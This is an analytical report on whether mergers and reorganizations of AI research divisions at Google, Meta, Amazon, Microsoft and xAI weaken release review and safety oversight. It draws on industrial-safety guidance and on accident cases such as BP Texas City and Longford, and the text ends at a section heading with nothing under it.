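# Mergers and reorganizations of AI research divisions as a safety hazard

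## AI research divisions and how they have been reorganized

An AI research division is the part of a company that designs and trains its artificial intelligence models. Examples include Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Amazon and Microsoft have units that do the same work. Their most important products are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind Google's Gemini chatbot.

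Companies often reorganize their AI research divisions. In this report, a reorganization is any merger, split, transfer, change of reporting line or large cut that alters a whole division. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, moved more teams into the combined division in 2024 and changed its leadership in 2026. Meta created a new division in June 2025, rearranged it in August and cut about 600 of its jobs in October. In oil refining, aviation and other high-hazard industries, safety specialists treat such restructuring as a possible cause of accidents, because it can change who makes a dangerous decision, who checks it and who answers for it. People disagree about whether the same concern applies to AI. Executives who order reorganizations tend to argue that bringing scattered teams together makes decisions simpler and responsibility clearer, which would improve safety.

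### What the divisions do

Google's division grew out of two laboratories with different habits. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, made its name with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) reported that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google products. The other laboratory, the Brain team, was part of Google Research, which developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

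By August 2026, little of that distance from products remained. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that a single executive at Google DeepMind now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis called the division "the AI engine room of Google". Meta's division has a similar span. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set it up with a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. The division included the company's model-building teams, its product teams and FAIR, its long-standing laboratory for fundamental research.

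One division may therefore contain the people who invent a technique, the people who use it to build a model and the people who release that model to the public. Pichai said in August 2026 that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Zuckerberg had claimed more than a billion for Meta's assistant a year earlier.

### From training to release

A frontier model starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, computers adjust the weights, usually over weeks or months, until the model can predict text and often images, sound and computer code. The result is a base model. In post-training, engineers then use worked examples, ratings and automatically graded tasks to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and declines certain requests.

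Testing overlaps with both phases. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published safety rules of twelve developers. Nine of the twelve sets of rules cover when and how often to test, typically during training, before release and after it. Some tests measure how useful a model is, and others look for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. For its early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on an open-source biology benchmark. In red-team exercises, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behavior.

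A low test score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, because a model that fails without the right tool or prompt may later succeed for a more patient user. Seven of the twelve developers therefore state that their tests should draw out a model's full capability, which requires time, expertise, and access to the model before it is finished.

Release review consists of the tests and expert checks that come before a release decision. Larger developers have standing bodies for parts of this work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility, that evaluates the division's research and projects. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model might cause severe harm.

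Reviewers supply evidence and advice, but somebody must hold the decision right, meaning the recognized authority to approve, delay or refuse a release. A release can mean letting the company's own staff use a model widely, opening it to selected testers, selling access to it, building it into a consumer app, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. The company can later withdraw an app or a paid service, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

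Different teams handle different stages of this path. Trainers pass the model to testers, testers pass their results to reviewers, and reviewers advise an executive. A reorganization can move any of these people to another division, put them under another manager or remove them from the company, even while a model is halfway to release.

### Safety frameworks, safety cases and model cards

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework owner is the person or body responsible for applying the rules and keeping them up to date.

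A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail transport wrote safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. The stated use matters because an argument that holds for a model used only inside a company may fail once the public has access.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes, usually at release, describing a model's abilities, tests and limits. Some companies call a longer version a system card. For people outside the company, the card is often the main evidence of what testing took place.

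The safety framework is the most directly relevant of these documents to release decisions, because its thresholds tie test results to action. The OpenAI framework that METR examined requires safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" capability, and even during development for a model with a "Critical" capability. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for stopping a planned deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

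METR also counts accountability as an element of all twelve, but its test is only whether a company intends to set up internal and external oversight. A company can therefore pass without naming anyone who will answer for a particular release.

Safety frameworks were voluntary at first. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Even a binding framework relies on people to run the tests, compare the results with the thresholds and order a halt, and a company can reassign all of these people without changing the framework.

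### The main reorganizations since 2023

Speed is the reason companies give most often. When Hassabis (2023) announced the merger of DeepMind with the Brain team in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, he wrote of the need to work faster and to "simplify the way we make decisions". Pichai gave much the same reason in *Building for our AI future* for the consolidation that Reuters (2024) reported on April 18. That October, Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that he expected the transfer of the Gemini app team to bring new models into the app more quickly.

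Meta's explanations are similar. In a memo of June 30, 2025, obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, formerly head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, in charge of the new division. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, reports that Wang conceded in an August email to staff that reorganizations can be disruptive but promised "more velocity over the long term". *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, by Urwin, lists the four groups that resulted. In a memo that Bloomberg saw and reported in *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025), Wang justified the October job cuts by saying that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Some of those conversations may have been unnecessary, but testers may have used others to raise objections.

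Other reorganizations have had more to do with products and computing power. Amazon reorganized to gain from designing models, chips and cloud software together. Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) dates the change to December 17. Microsoft announced a single organization for its Copilot assistants, which would free Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to concentrate on frontier models, according to Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Fortune (2026) described the aim as streamlining a sprawling range of products. The rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, to build data centers in space, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). Musk, who owned both companies, expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, according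 to Fortune (2026).

Google has also cited safety as a reason for moving teams both into and out of Google DeepMind. In April 2024 Pichai moved Responsible AI teams into the division to bring them closer to the model builders, and promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported a plan to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of it. Google told critics that the change would bring its responsibility teams closer together, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

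| Date | What moved | Company's stated reason | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20, 2023 | Google: DeepMind and the Brain team merge into Google DeepMind | Faster progress and simpler decisions | Hassabis |
| April 18, 2024 | Google: model-building and Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to Google DeepMind | Model building in one place; responsibility staff closer to it | Pichai; Reuters |
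| October 17, 2024 | Google: the Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Better feedback and quicker deployment of new models | Pichai |
| June 30, 2025 | Meta: model, product and FAIR teams, plus a new laboratory, form Meta Superintelligence Labs | "Personal superintelligence for everyone"; reaching the frontier in about a year | Fortune |
| August 19, 2025 | Meta: the division splits into TBD Lab, FAIR, Products and Applied Research, and MSL Infra | More speed over the long term | Urwin; Goldman |
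| October 22, 2025 | Meta: about 600 jobs go from the division, none of them in TBD Lab, which builds its large language models | Fewer conversations for each decision | Bloomberg |
| December 17, 2025 | Amazon: AI models, chip development and quantum computing come under Peter DeSantis | Joint design of models, chips and cloud systems | Amazon; Bloomberg |
| February 2, 2026 | xAI: SpaceX announces its acquisition of the company | Data centers in space | Tamsut |
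| March 17, 2026 | Microsoft: consumer and commercial Copilot teams unite; Suleyman turns to frontier models | A more integrated product and stronger in-house models | Nadella and Suleyman; Fortune |
| August 5, 2026 | Google: Hassabis hands daily control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and becomes its chair | Time for Hassabis to work on the long-term future of AI; faster work at the frontier | Pichai and Hassabis |
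| Early September 2026 (planned) | Google: the responsibility team of about 90 moves from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy | Responsibility teams closer together | DIGITIMES; Blueprint for Free Speech |

Several of these reorganizations came when the company was behind its rivals or its own schedule. Alba and Love presented the 2023 merger as an attempt to catch up in AI. Meta's new division followed the disappointing reception of its Llama 4 models. In August 2026 Google's next flagship model was months late, as Nolan noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is the usual pattern, reviewers may get new managers just when the pressure to release is greatest. However, Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman that repeated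 changes of direction come with any technology race, though he was talking about Meta's business prospects, not safety.

Much is still unsettled on the day a reorganization is announced. In 2023, Hassabis told staff that they would have many questions about the new unit and that answers would come as rapidly as possible. Zuckerberg wrote that Nat Friedman, who was to head AI products, would work with a colleague to define that role. Amazon's chief executive left most of the new organization's design for DeSantis to announce later, and Microsoft's leaders had "the next few weeks" to align their teams.

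Google, Amazon and Microsoft published their messages to staff about six of the changes, and Fortune printed Zuckerberg's memo. None of the seven identifies the person who may approve or stop the release of a frontier model, and only Pichai's April 2024 message covers the teams that test for harm. These omissions prove little, since a company can settle such matters in internal documents or in its safety framework. But outsiders still have to find out who decides on a release after a reorganization, whether release reviews continue, and who is accountable for the result.

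A reorganization can strengthen or weaken safety oversight. It may leave two executives each believing they have the authority to make a decision, or give one executive authority that two used to dispute. Testers may lose access to unreleased models, or gain it by moving closer to the engineers. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision afterwards and bear its consequences. It may become clearer under a single head, but it may lapse if the executive who approved a model has changed posts by the time the harm is discovered.

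## Why a reorganization can be a hazard

Regulators of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use the term "organizational change" for the kinds of changes that AI companies have been making to their research divisions. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines it as any change to roles, responsibilities, structure or staffing that may directly or indirectly affect the control of a hazard. This includes mergers, outsourcing, job cuts, new reporting lines and changes to key personnel. *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change*, a 2020 guide from the energy industry's professional body, the Energy Institute, gives merging two roles into one as an example of a small organizational change.

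American regulators apply a narrower test. In *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), Fairfax, who directed enforcement at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), set out the agency's position that a merger or budget cut requires a safety review only if it leads to changes in a hazardous plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. Changes among head-office staff who are not involved in operations or maintenance do not require one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, had asked OSHA in 2007 to require reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that may affect safety. The board rated OSHA's response unacceptable, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the broadest test, set out in *Organisational change* (2024), which is to assume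 that every change can affect safety unless the operator demonstrates otherwise.

Some AI reorganizations would meet HSE's definition but might not meet OSHA's. Google's plan to move its responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs changes a reporting line, which is on HSE's list. The move would matter under OSHA's reasoning only if it changed how someone tests or releases a model.

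### Hazard, harm and transition

A hazard is something that can cause harm, so a tank of flammable gas is a hazard even if it never leaks. In AI, the most obvious hazard is a model with a dangerous ability, such as one that could help somebody carry out an attack. A reorganization is a hazard only in a secondary sense, because it can weaken the controls on another hazard.

In 1992, fires killed five employees of Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reports that, because of a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the job under an overworked area manager. The sludge was dangerous before the reorganization, but the company had become less able to manage it.

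HSE asks companies to assess the risks of the finished structure separately from the risks of the transition. A finished structure may have too few testers, or two executives with authority over the same decision. During the transition, people have to learn new jobs, write new procedures and hand over tasks while doing their ordinary work, so the workload usually rises for a time even if the aim is to cut jobs. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024), guidance from a California county, also distinguishes permanent from temporary changes in workload. Repeated transitions may also cause change fatigue, in which staff become exhausted and withdrawn.

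A reorganization can therefore be dangerous for a few months even if the resulting structure is good. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits this danger in American airline mergers by keeping the two airlines separate. The FAA's *How Does That Work?* explains that each carrier operates under its own certificate until a single management team has operational control of the whole company. Microsoft, by contrast, announced its new Copilot structure before aligning the teams.

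### Latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed an influential account of how weaknesses in an organization lead to accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate effect, usually by people such as pilots and control room staff. Latent failures are earlier decisions that may cause no harm until something else goes wrong, and senior people have the most opportunity to create them. Reason later called them latent conditions, and in *Human error* (2000) he noted that the decisions behind them need not be mistaken.

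Reason compared an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Some latent conditions are lasting holes in a safeguard, such as a procedure that nobody can follow. Others make mistakes more likely by leaving people tired, rushed or inexperienced. A reorganization can create both kinds, for example by leaving a test without an owner and giving the remaining testers too much work.

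Reason's early evidence came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had analyzed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants and identified 387 root causes. Human performance accounted for 52% of the causes. Failure to follow procedures made up 16% of that group, so Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the causes. Most of the others lay in maintenance or management decisions. These figures are good evidence that problems often start outside the control room, but they are of little use for judging reorganizations, because the analysis had no category for them.

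A changed role is harder to see than a changed pipe or valve. An engineer can inspect a valve and compare it with a drawing. The nearest equivalent for roles is an organization chart, but a chart shows only positions in the structure, which ONR calls posts. A role is a specific activity or responsibility, and it can disappear even when every post remains on the new chart. According to HSE, important knowledge, relationships and activities go unrecorded at most sites, and a company can lose them unless it makes an effort to capture them.

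A company may also describe a change in a way that hides its main effect. In an example from the Energy Institute, a change described as the relocation of a facility mainly separates technicians from the team they work with. A company may also divide a major change into several minor ones and assess each by itself, which ONR calls "salami slicing". The effects can be hard to notice too, since a test that nobody runs produces no visible sign of a problem, such as the leak from a broken valve.

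### An invented example

Suppose a company has two laboratories, North and South, that build separate AI models. Each tests its own models to see whether they could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then merges the laboratories to build a single model. North's managers assume South will run the biology test because South has more biologists, while South's managers assume North will run it because North has the finished model. Each laboratory's plan lists the test as the other's job. The executive who approves releases sees the test in both plans and is reassured, although neither laboratory plans to run it.

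The first two models from the merged laboratory contain little knowledge of biology, so the missing test makes no difference. The third could give an attacker real help, and the company releases it without the test. *No Blame No Gain?*, an article on errors in medicine, describes the same kind of latent error, in which problems in organizational structure may leave people unaware that a task is their responsibility.

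### The argument in four premises

The case for treating reorganizations as a hazard can be put as follows:

1. Safety controls are the work of particular people in particular roles.
2. Reorganizations alter or remove some of those roles.
3. Companies seldom check the effect beforehand.
4. The resulting gap stays hidden until a demanding case arrives, such as a model with a new and dangerous ability.

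An unchecked reorganization raises the chance that a lab will release a model that a properly working review would have delayed or stopped.

Some safety defenses don't depend on particular people or roles. James Reason counted alarms and automatic shutdowns among an organization's defenses, and an AI company's filters can keep blocking dangerous requests no matter who is in charge. But release review depends heavily on people's judgment.

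Many reorganizations do not affect such roles. ONR sorts organizational changes into four categories by how much damage they could do if the operator planned or carried them out badly. The lowest category includes cuts to teams with little or no safety role, and a like-for-like replacement of one person need not trigger a review at all. However, ONR's examples for the highest category include any change that involves more than one business unit, division or site. By that standard, the merger of DeepMind with the Brain team would have required the most thorough assessment.

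The claim that companies seldom check how a reorganization will affect safety rests mainly on regulators' experience. HSE states that companies usually analyze and control organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to plant or processes, but it gives no figures. Some industries do require a formal check before a reorganization, called management of organizational change. British nuclear site licenses require operators to classify and justify changes that may affect safety, and American airlines go through a six-phase process before they can complete a merger. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often AI companies make such checks, because a company can make them without publishing anything.

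A reorganization can leave gaps that stay hidden for months or years. HSE warns that the effects of a change may take six months to a year to appear. The Energy Institute describes a company that cuts its specialist engineers and discovers what it has lost only two years later, when an unusual problem comes up. However, large companies reorganize so often that an investigator who looks back from almost any accident will find a reorganization, so finding one is weak evidence that it contributed. *Potential impacts to process safety management from mergers, acquisitions, downsizing, and re‐engineering* (Philley, 2002) examines several incidents for the effects of such changes, but a collection of incidents cannot show how many similar changes went well. The same doubt applies to the Texas City refinery explosion and the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which investigators partly traced to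 reorganizations.

The 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Between 1993 and 1998, Esso had reduced the number of supervisors and associated staff from 25 to 17. It had also moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne as part of a restructuring. Esso did not assess the risks of either change, but the official inquiry concluded that a link between this failure and the accident was "hard to evaluate". An assessment might have exposed weaknesses in training and communication, but it would not necessarily have prevented the explosion.

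Reason wrote in 1990 that the idea of latent failures would fail if people could identify them only in retrospect. Anybody who compared the two laboratories' plans before the release would have found that the biology test was missing. It is less clear that a check could detect subtler losses, such as the loss of a tester's habit of calling a colleague when a result looks odd.

### Common mergers and rare accidents

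If reorganizations are dangerous, it may seem odd that so many pass without an accident. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is not a contradiction. Suppose that one model in twenty has a dangerous ability, and that each of three independent checks misses it one time in ten. The chance that any given release is a dangerous model that got past all three checks is

1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/20,000.

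If a merger eliminates one of the checks, the risk rises tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, but nearly every merger would still appear harmless. These numbers are invented, and real checks are not fully independent. A single team may run several of them, so a reorganization that disrupts that team weakens them all at once.

Studies that follow companies forward in time are a more serious challenge, because they avoid the hindsight problem and some find that safety improved. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, compared workplaces whose parent companies had been bought out with similar workplaces at other companies. After buyouts of publicly traded American firms, annual injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% of their earlier average. The decline appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Executives attributed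 it to closer monitoring and a focus on core operations, among other changes.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at American nuclear reactors after utilities sold them to independent power producers, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold, about half of the country's commercial reactors, with those that were not, before and after the sales.

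Both studies are evidence against the general claim that upheaval at the top makes work more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because falls and strains happen often enough for researchers to count, while a bad release may happen once or never. A company can also do well on ordinary injuries and badly on major hazards. One analysis of the Longford explosion lists a focus on lost-time injury rates among the contributing factors. In a summary of the nuclear research, Hausman (2014) cautions that the risk of catastrophe cannot be measured directly and that the result depends on a strong regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants. Moreover, both studies concern changes of ownership, which may leave the people who run the safety checks in their old jobs.

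### Pressure and the old structure

Competitive pressure could explain both a reorganization and a bad release. A company that is falling behind may merge its laboratories and also rush its next model, and canceling the merger would not relieve the pressure. The AI cases do not show whether this is the explanation, because Google and Meta were both trying to catch up when Google merged its laboratories in 2023 and Meta created its new division. There are also too few frontier developers for a comparison like Hausman's. Still, the gap between North and South could appear without haste, even in a company with no rivals, although rushed managers are less likely to compare their plans.

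The old structure may also have been worse. ONR tells its inspectors to check that operators do not simply assume their existing structure is adequate. If North had only a poor biology test before the merger and South had a good one, even a careless merger might help by putting South's biologists to work on every model.

Given this objection, the four premises better support a narrower conclusion, that an unchecked reorganization is more dangerous than the same reorganization with a competent check. They do not show that an unchecked reorganization is more dangerous than not reorganizing, because that depends on how good the old arrangements were.

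### The argument for consolidation

Supporters of consolidation can give an argument of the same form:

1. When two teams do similar work, it is often unclear which of them must run a test or may stop a release.
2. Unclear authority allows tests to lapse and objections to go unanswered.
3. A single division under one executive gives each task and decision one owner.
4. An owner whom everyone can identify has more reason to make sure that the work gets done.

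Therefore, consolidation lowers the chance of a bad release.

The invented example also shows how a merger could reduce the hazard. If North and South had been separate divisions contributing to one model, each could have left the biology test to the other for the same reasons. Merging them under an executive who wrote a single list of tests, with the name of the person responsible beside each, would have closed the gap.

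Safety bodies accept much of this reasoning. HSE and the Energy Institute write that organizational change can clarify accountability, and the Energy Institute adds that merging companies can share a larger pool of safety expertise. The FAA will not issue a merged airline's certificate until one set of managers controls the entire operation. Evidence from nuclear power is also encouraging. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10% increase in the operating efficiency of American reactors, mostly because outages became rarer and shorter. Hausman suggests that the new owners had a strong financial reason to avoid unsafe events, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. An AI company may not lose money as quickly after a bad release.

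Longford is evidence both for and against centralization. Esso's head office had made its operating subsidiaries responsible for safety. It encouraged the plant to study its hazards systematically but exercised no direct control, so the plant was able to postpone the study indefinitely. Stronger central authority might have made the plant do it. But centralization also took the engineers away from the plant, so operators lost access to their expertise and the engineers no longer knew in detail what the operators were doing.

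The argument is weakest in assuming that a single executive gives every task an owner. North and South had one executive after their merger, and the test still went missing. ONR lists unclear managerial responsibilities, the problem that consolidation is supposed to solve, among the possible results of corporate mergers.

Duplication can also be a safeguard. If two teams test the same model independently, one may catch what the other misses, and a merger that keeps only one of them removes a layer of defense in Reason's Swiss cheese model. A company can avoid this loss by giving one executive the authority to decide while keeping two groups of testers. Those testers also need someone senior to listen to them. ONR warns that a nuclear operator may lose independent, authoritative advice if its head of safety no longer sits on the board or executive team.

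## Two accidents traced to reorganization: BP Texas City and the Nimrod aircraft

Two official investigations each blamed a catastrophe partly on reorganization and described in detail how it may have contributed. The first was a 2005 explosion at an oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, six years after its owner, Amoco, merged with BP. The second was a fire aboard a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, after eight years of reform at the Ministry of Defence. Other explanations are plausible in both cases.

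The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is based on 370 interviews about Texas City and a review of more than 30,000 documents. The board urged BP to commission a separate inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but its job did not include finding the root causes of the explosion.

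### The explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting an isomerization unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower. The startup procedure called for draining liquid to storage, but an operator had closed the valve, so none left the tower. Because of a faulty gauge, the control-room display indicated 7.9 feet of liquid at 1:04 p.m., when the tower held 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

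Liquid then spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves emptied into a drum with a 113-foot vent stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum.

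Several controls could have interrupted this sequence. An automatic shutoff would have kept the tower from overfilling. A second control-room operator might have noticed that liquid was going in and not coming out. A flare system, which catches liquid in a large drum and burns off the remaining gas, would have been much safer than an open stack. Placing the trailers farther away would have put fewer people in danger. The merger might help explain why so many controls were missing at once.

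### From the merger to the explosion

BP and Amoco merged on December 31, 1998. Amoco had a central group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases rather than everyday injuries such as falls. The group wrote standards for the refineries and reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP disbanded it and gave its function to one adviser in the London head office. Voluntary committees took over some of the work, mostly by sharing advice informally. The former Amoco refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications, but nobody updated them.

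BP ran its refineries as separate business units, each responsible for its own safety and financial results. In 1999 its chief executive told the units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery's leader thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year. It cut maintenance, inspection staff, fire drills, safety committee meetings and its central training organization. Its capital spending on safe operation and compliance with health, safety and environmental law fell by 45% from 1998 to 1999.

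BP reorganized the site again in 2001, combining the refinery with nearby chemical plants under one site director. The refinery's process safety department, whose reporting line had already changed in 2000, joined a service group for the whole complex and no longer reported to the head of the refinery. BP also moved the isomerization unit to the chemicals business because that business used most of the unit's products. In 2004 BP dissolved the complex, returned the unit to the refinery and put the process safety staff into a new department with a new manager. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

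Managers received many warnings during these years. In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which found more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident. A follow-up analysis attributed these problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending. In 2003 BP's auditors described a "checkbook mentality," meaning that managers spent the money they had and did not ask for more when the risks required it.

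In late 2004 the Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 refinery employees and interviewed 112. It found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." When the refinery's leaders asked why safety was so hard to manage there, the consultants replied that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time. On March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

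BP's executives had considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates were improving. The refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average, although three workers had died there in 2004. The Baker Panel, quoted by the oil-industry journalist Izundu, wrote that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that process safety was acceptable.

### How the merger may have weakened the unit's controls

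The U.S. Chemical Safety Board first cites the loss of people who could object. A senior executive had represented Amoco's process safety staff, while BP's were scattered and junior. The Baker Panel wrote of "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

BP's performance contracts gave decision-makers strong reasons to save money, since financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight. Health, safety and environmental measures typically counted for less than 20%, and the safety measures covered injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety. Cost targets made up half of the refinery's bonus formula.

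BP also made the cuts without a formal safety check. Its policy required managers to make sure that organizational changes did not endanger operations, and the refinery had a procedure for reviewing changes to staffing and organization. Managers discussed the larger changes informally but generally did not use the procedure, and federal rules did not require them to.

The effects on the isomerization unit are clearest in the control room. In 1999 BP merged two control-room positions, leaving a single operator to run the isomerization unit and a neighboring unit. In this case the refinery did review the change, and the reviewers recommended an extra operator during startups. In 2001 BP gave the same operator a third unit, and reviewers again called for two operators. Managers provided the second operator only for certain stages of a startup. About five months before the explosion, a supervisor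 warned that the three units needed two operators. On March 23, the day of the explosion, one operator was running all three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

Between 1998 and 2004 BP also cut the training staff for the Texas City complex from 28 to eight and halved the training budget. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching, and they tested operators' recall of facts rather than their ability to diagnose unusual problems. The training department asked for simulators from 2000 onward, but managers objected to the cost. No course taught control-room operators about the danger of overfilling a tower.

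Budget cuts also helped keep the open stack in use. In 2002 a BP project team considered connecting the unit's drum to a flare but rejected the idea, partly because the refinery had no current study of the unit's relief valves. The team learned that budget cuts had delayed the study by at least a year. The study was still unfinished when the unit exploded.

The placement of the trailers is a less obvious example of the merger's effect. BP had its own method for deciding where people could safely work, but Texas City kept using a workbook from Amoco, a company that no longer existed, and the workbook was less cautious than the industry guideline. In September 2004 the team reviewing the first trailer near the unit was supposed to analyze the site with the workbook, but no one on the team had been trained to use it. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers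 arrived without any assessment. The board does not blame the merger for the lack of training.

### The case against blaming the merger

The stack had been dangerous for decades. The refinery installed it in the 1950s, and in 1977 Amoco issued a standard that banned new stacks of this type and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. Amoco and BP then passed up at least seven opportunities to do so:

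| Date | Owner | Decision | Main reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Amoco | Converts the tower to a new use but keeps the open stack | None on record |
| 1992 | Amoco | Leaves flare work out of its ten-year capital plan | New regulations seemed unlikely to require it |
| 1992–1994 | Amoco | Contests a federal citation for a similar system elsewhere in the refinery | Amoco argued that the design met industry standards; regulators withdrew the citation |
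| 1993 | Amoco | Drops a plan to eliminate all such stacks | Cost of $400 million |
| 1997 | Amoco | Replaces the corroded drum and stack with similar equipment | Partly to protect profits and avoid triggering stricter environmental rules |
| Early 2002 | BP | Declines to size a new flare line to serve the unit | Saving of $150,000 and uncertainty about future regulations |
| 2002–2003 | BP | Chooses a cheaper alternative to a flare, then cancels that too | Missing valve study; project estimate rose from $6 million to $89 million |

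Five of the seven decisions came before the merger, as did five of the eight serious incidents involving the drum and stack between 1994 and 2004. Amoco had a central process safety group before the merger, yet the refinery disregarded the company's own standard. A stronger group might have done better in 2002, when connecting the unit to a new flare would have been relatively cheap, but Amoco's record gives little reason to assume so.

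Cost cutting had also started well before BP arrived. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and BP's first year accounted for a fall of 23.2%. Together these figures give a rough estimate of the reduction under Amoco:

1 − 0.48 / 0.768 ≈ 0.375.

Costs had therefore fallen by more than a third before the merger, although this is approximate because the two figures come from different BP documents. Amoco had also considered reducing staff at Texas City and another refinery by 18% to 31%, and in 1996 employees told the company that minimum staffing would leave them unable to manage emergencies. The merger did not start the cost cutting, but the cuts became much faster, rising from an average of about 7.5% a year under Amoco to 23% in a single year under BP.

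The Baker Panel found serious deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, including the one that BP had owned before it bought the others. After three serious incidents in 2000 at Grangemouth, a BP refinery in Scotland, British regulators criticized the company's decentralized management and its emphasis on short-term costs. BP's way of running refineries evidently could create hazards at sites it had not acquired from Amoco. The merger may have been dangerous mainly because it brought that approach to Texas City, where the equipment was already in poor condition.

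A refinery's own managers also made a difference. *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) reports that the panel found some of the five "far more effective than others in promoting process safety." The first head of Texas City under BP had also managed the refinery for Amoco, so the 1999 cuts were not simply the work of newcomers who did not know the plant.

### How much of the causal claim survives

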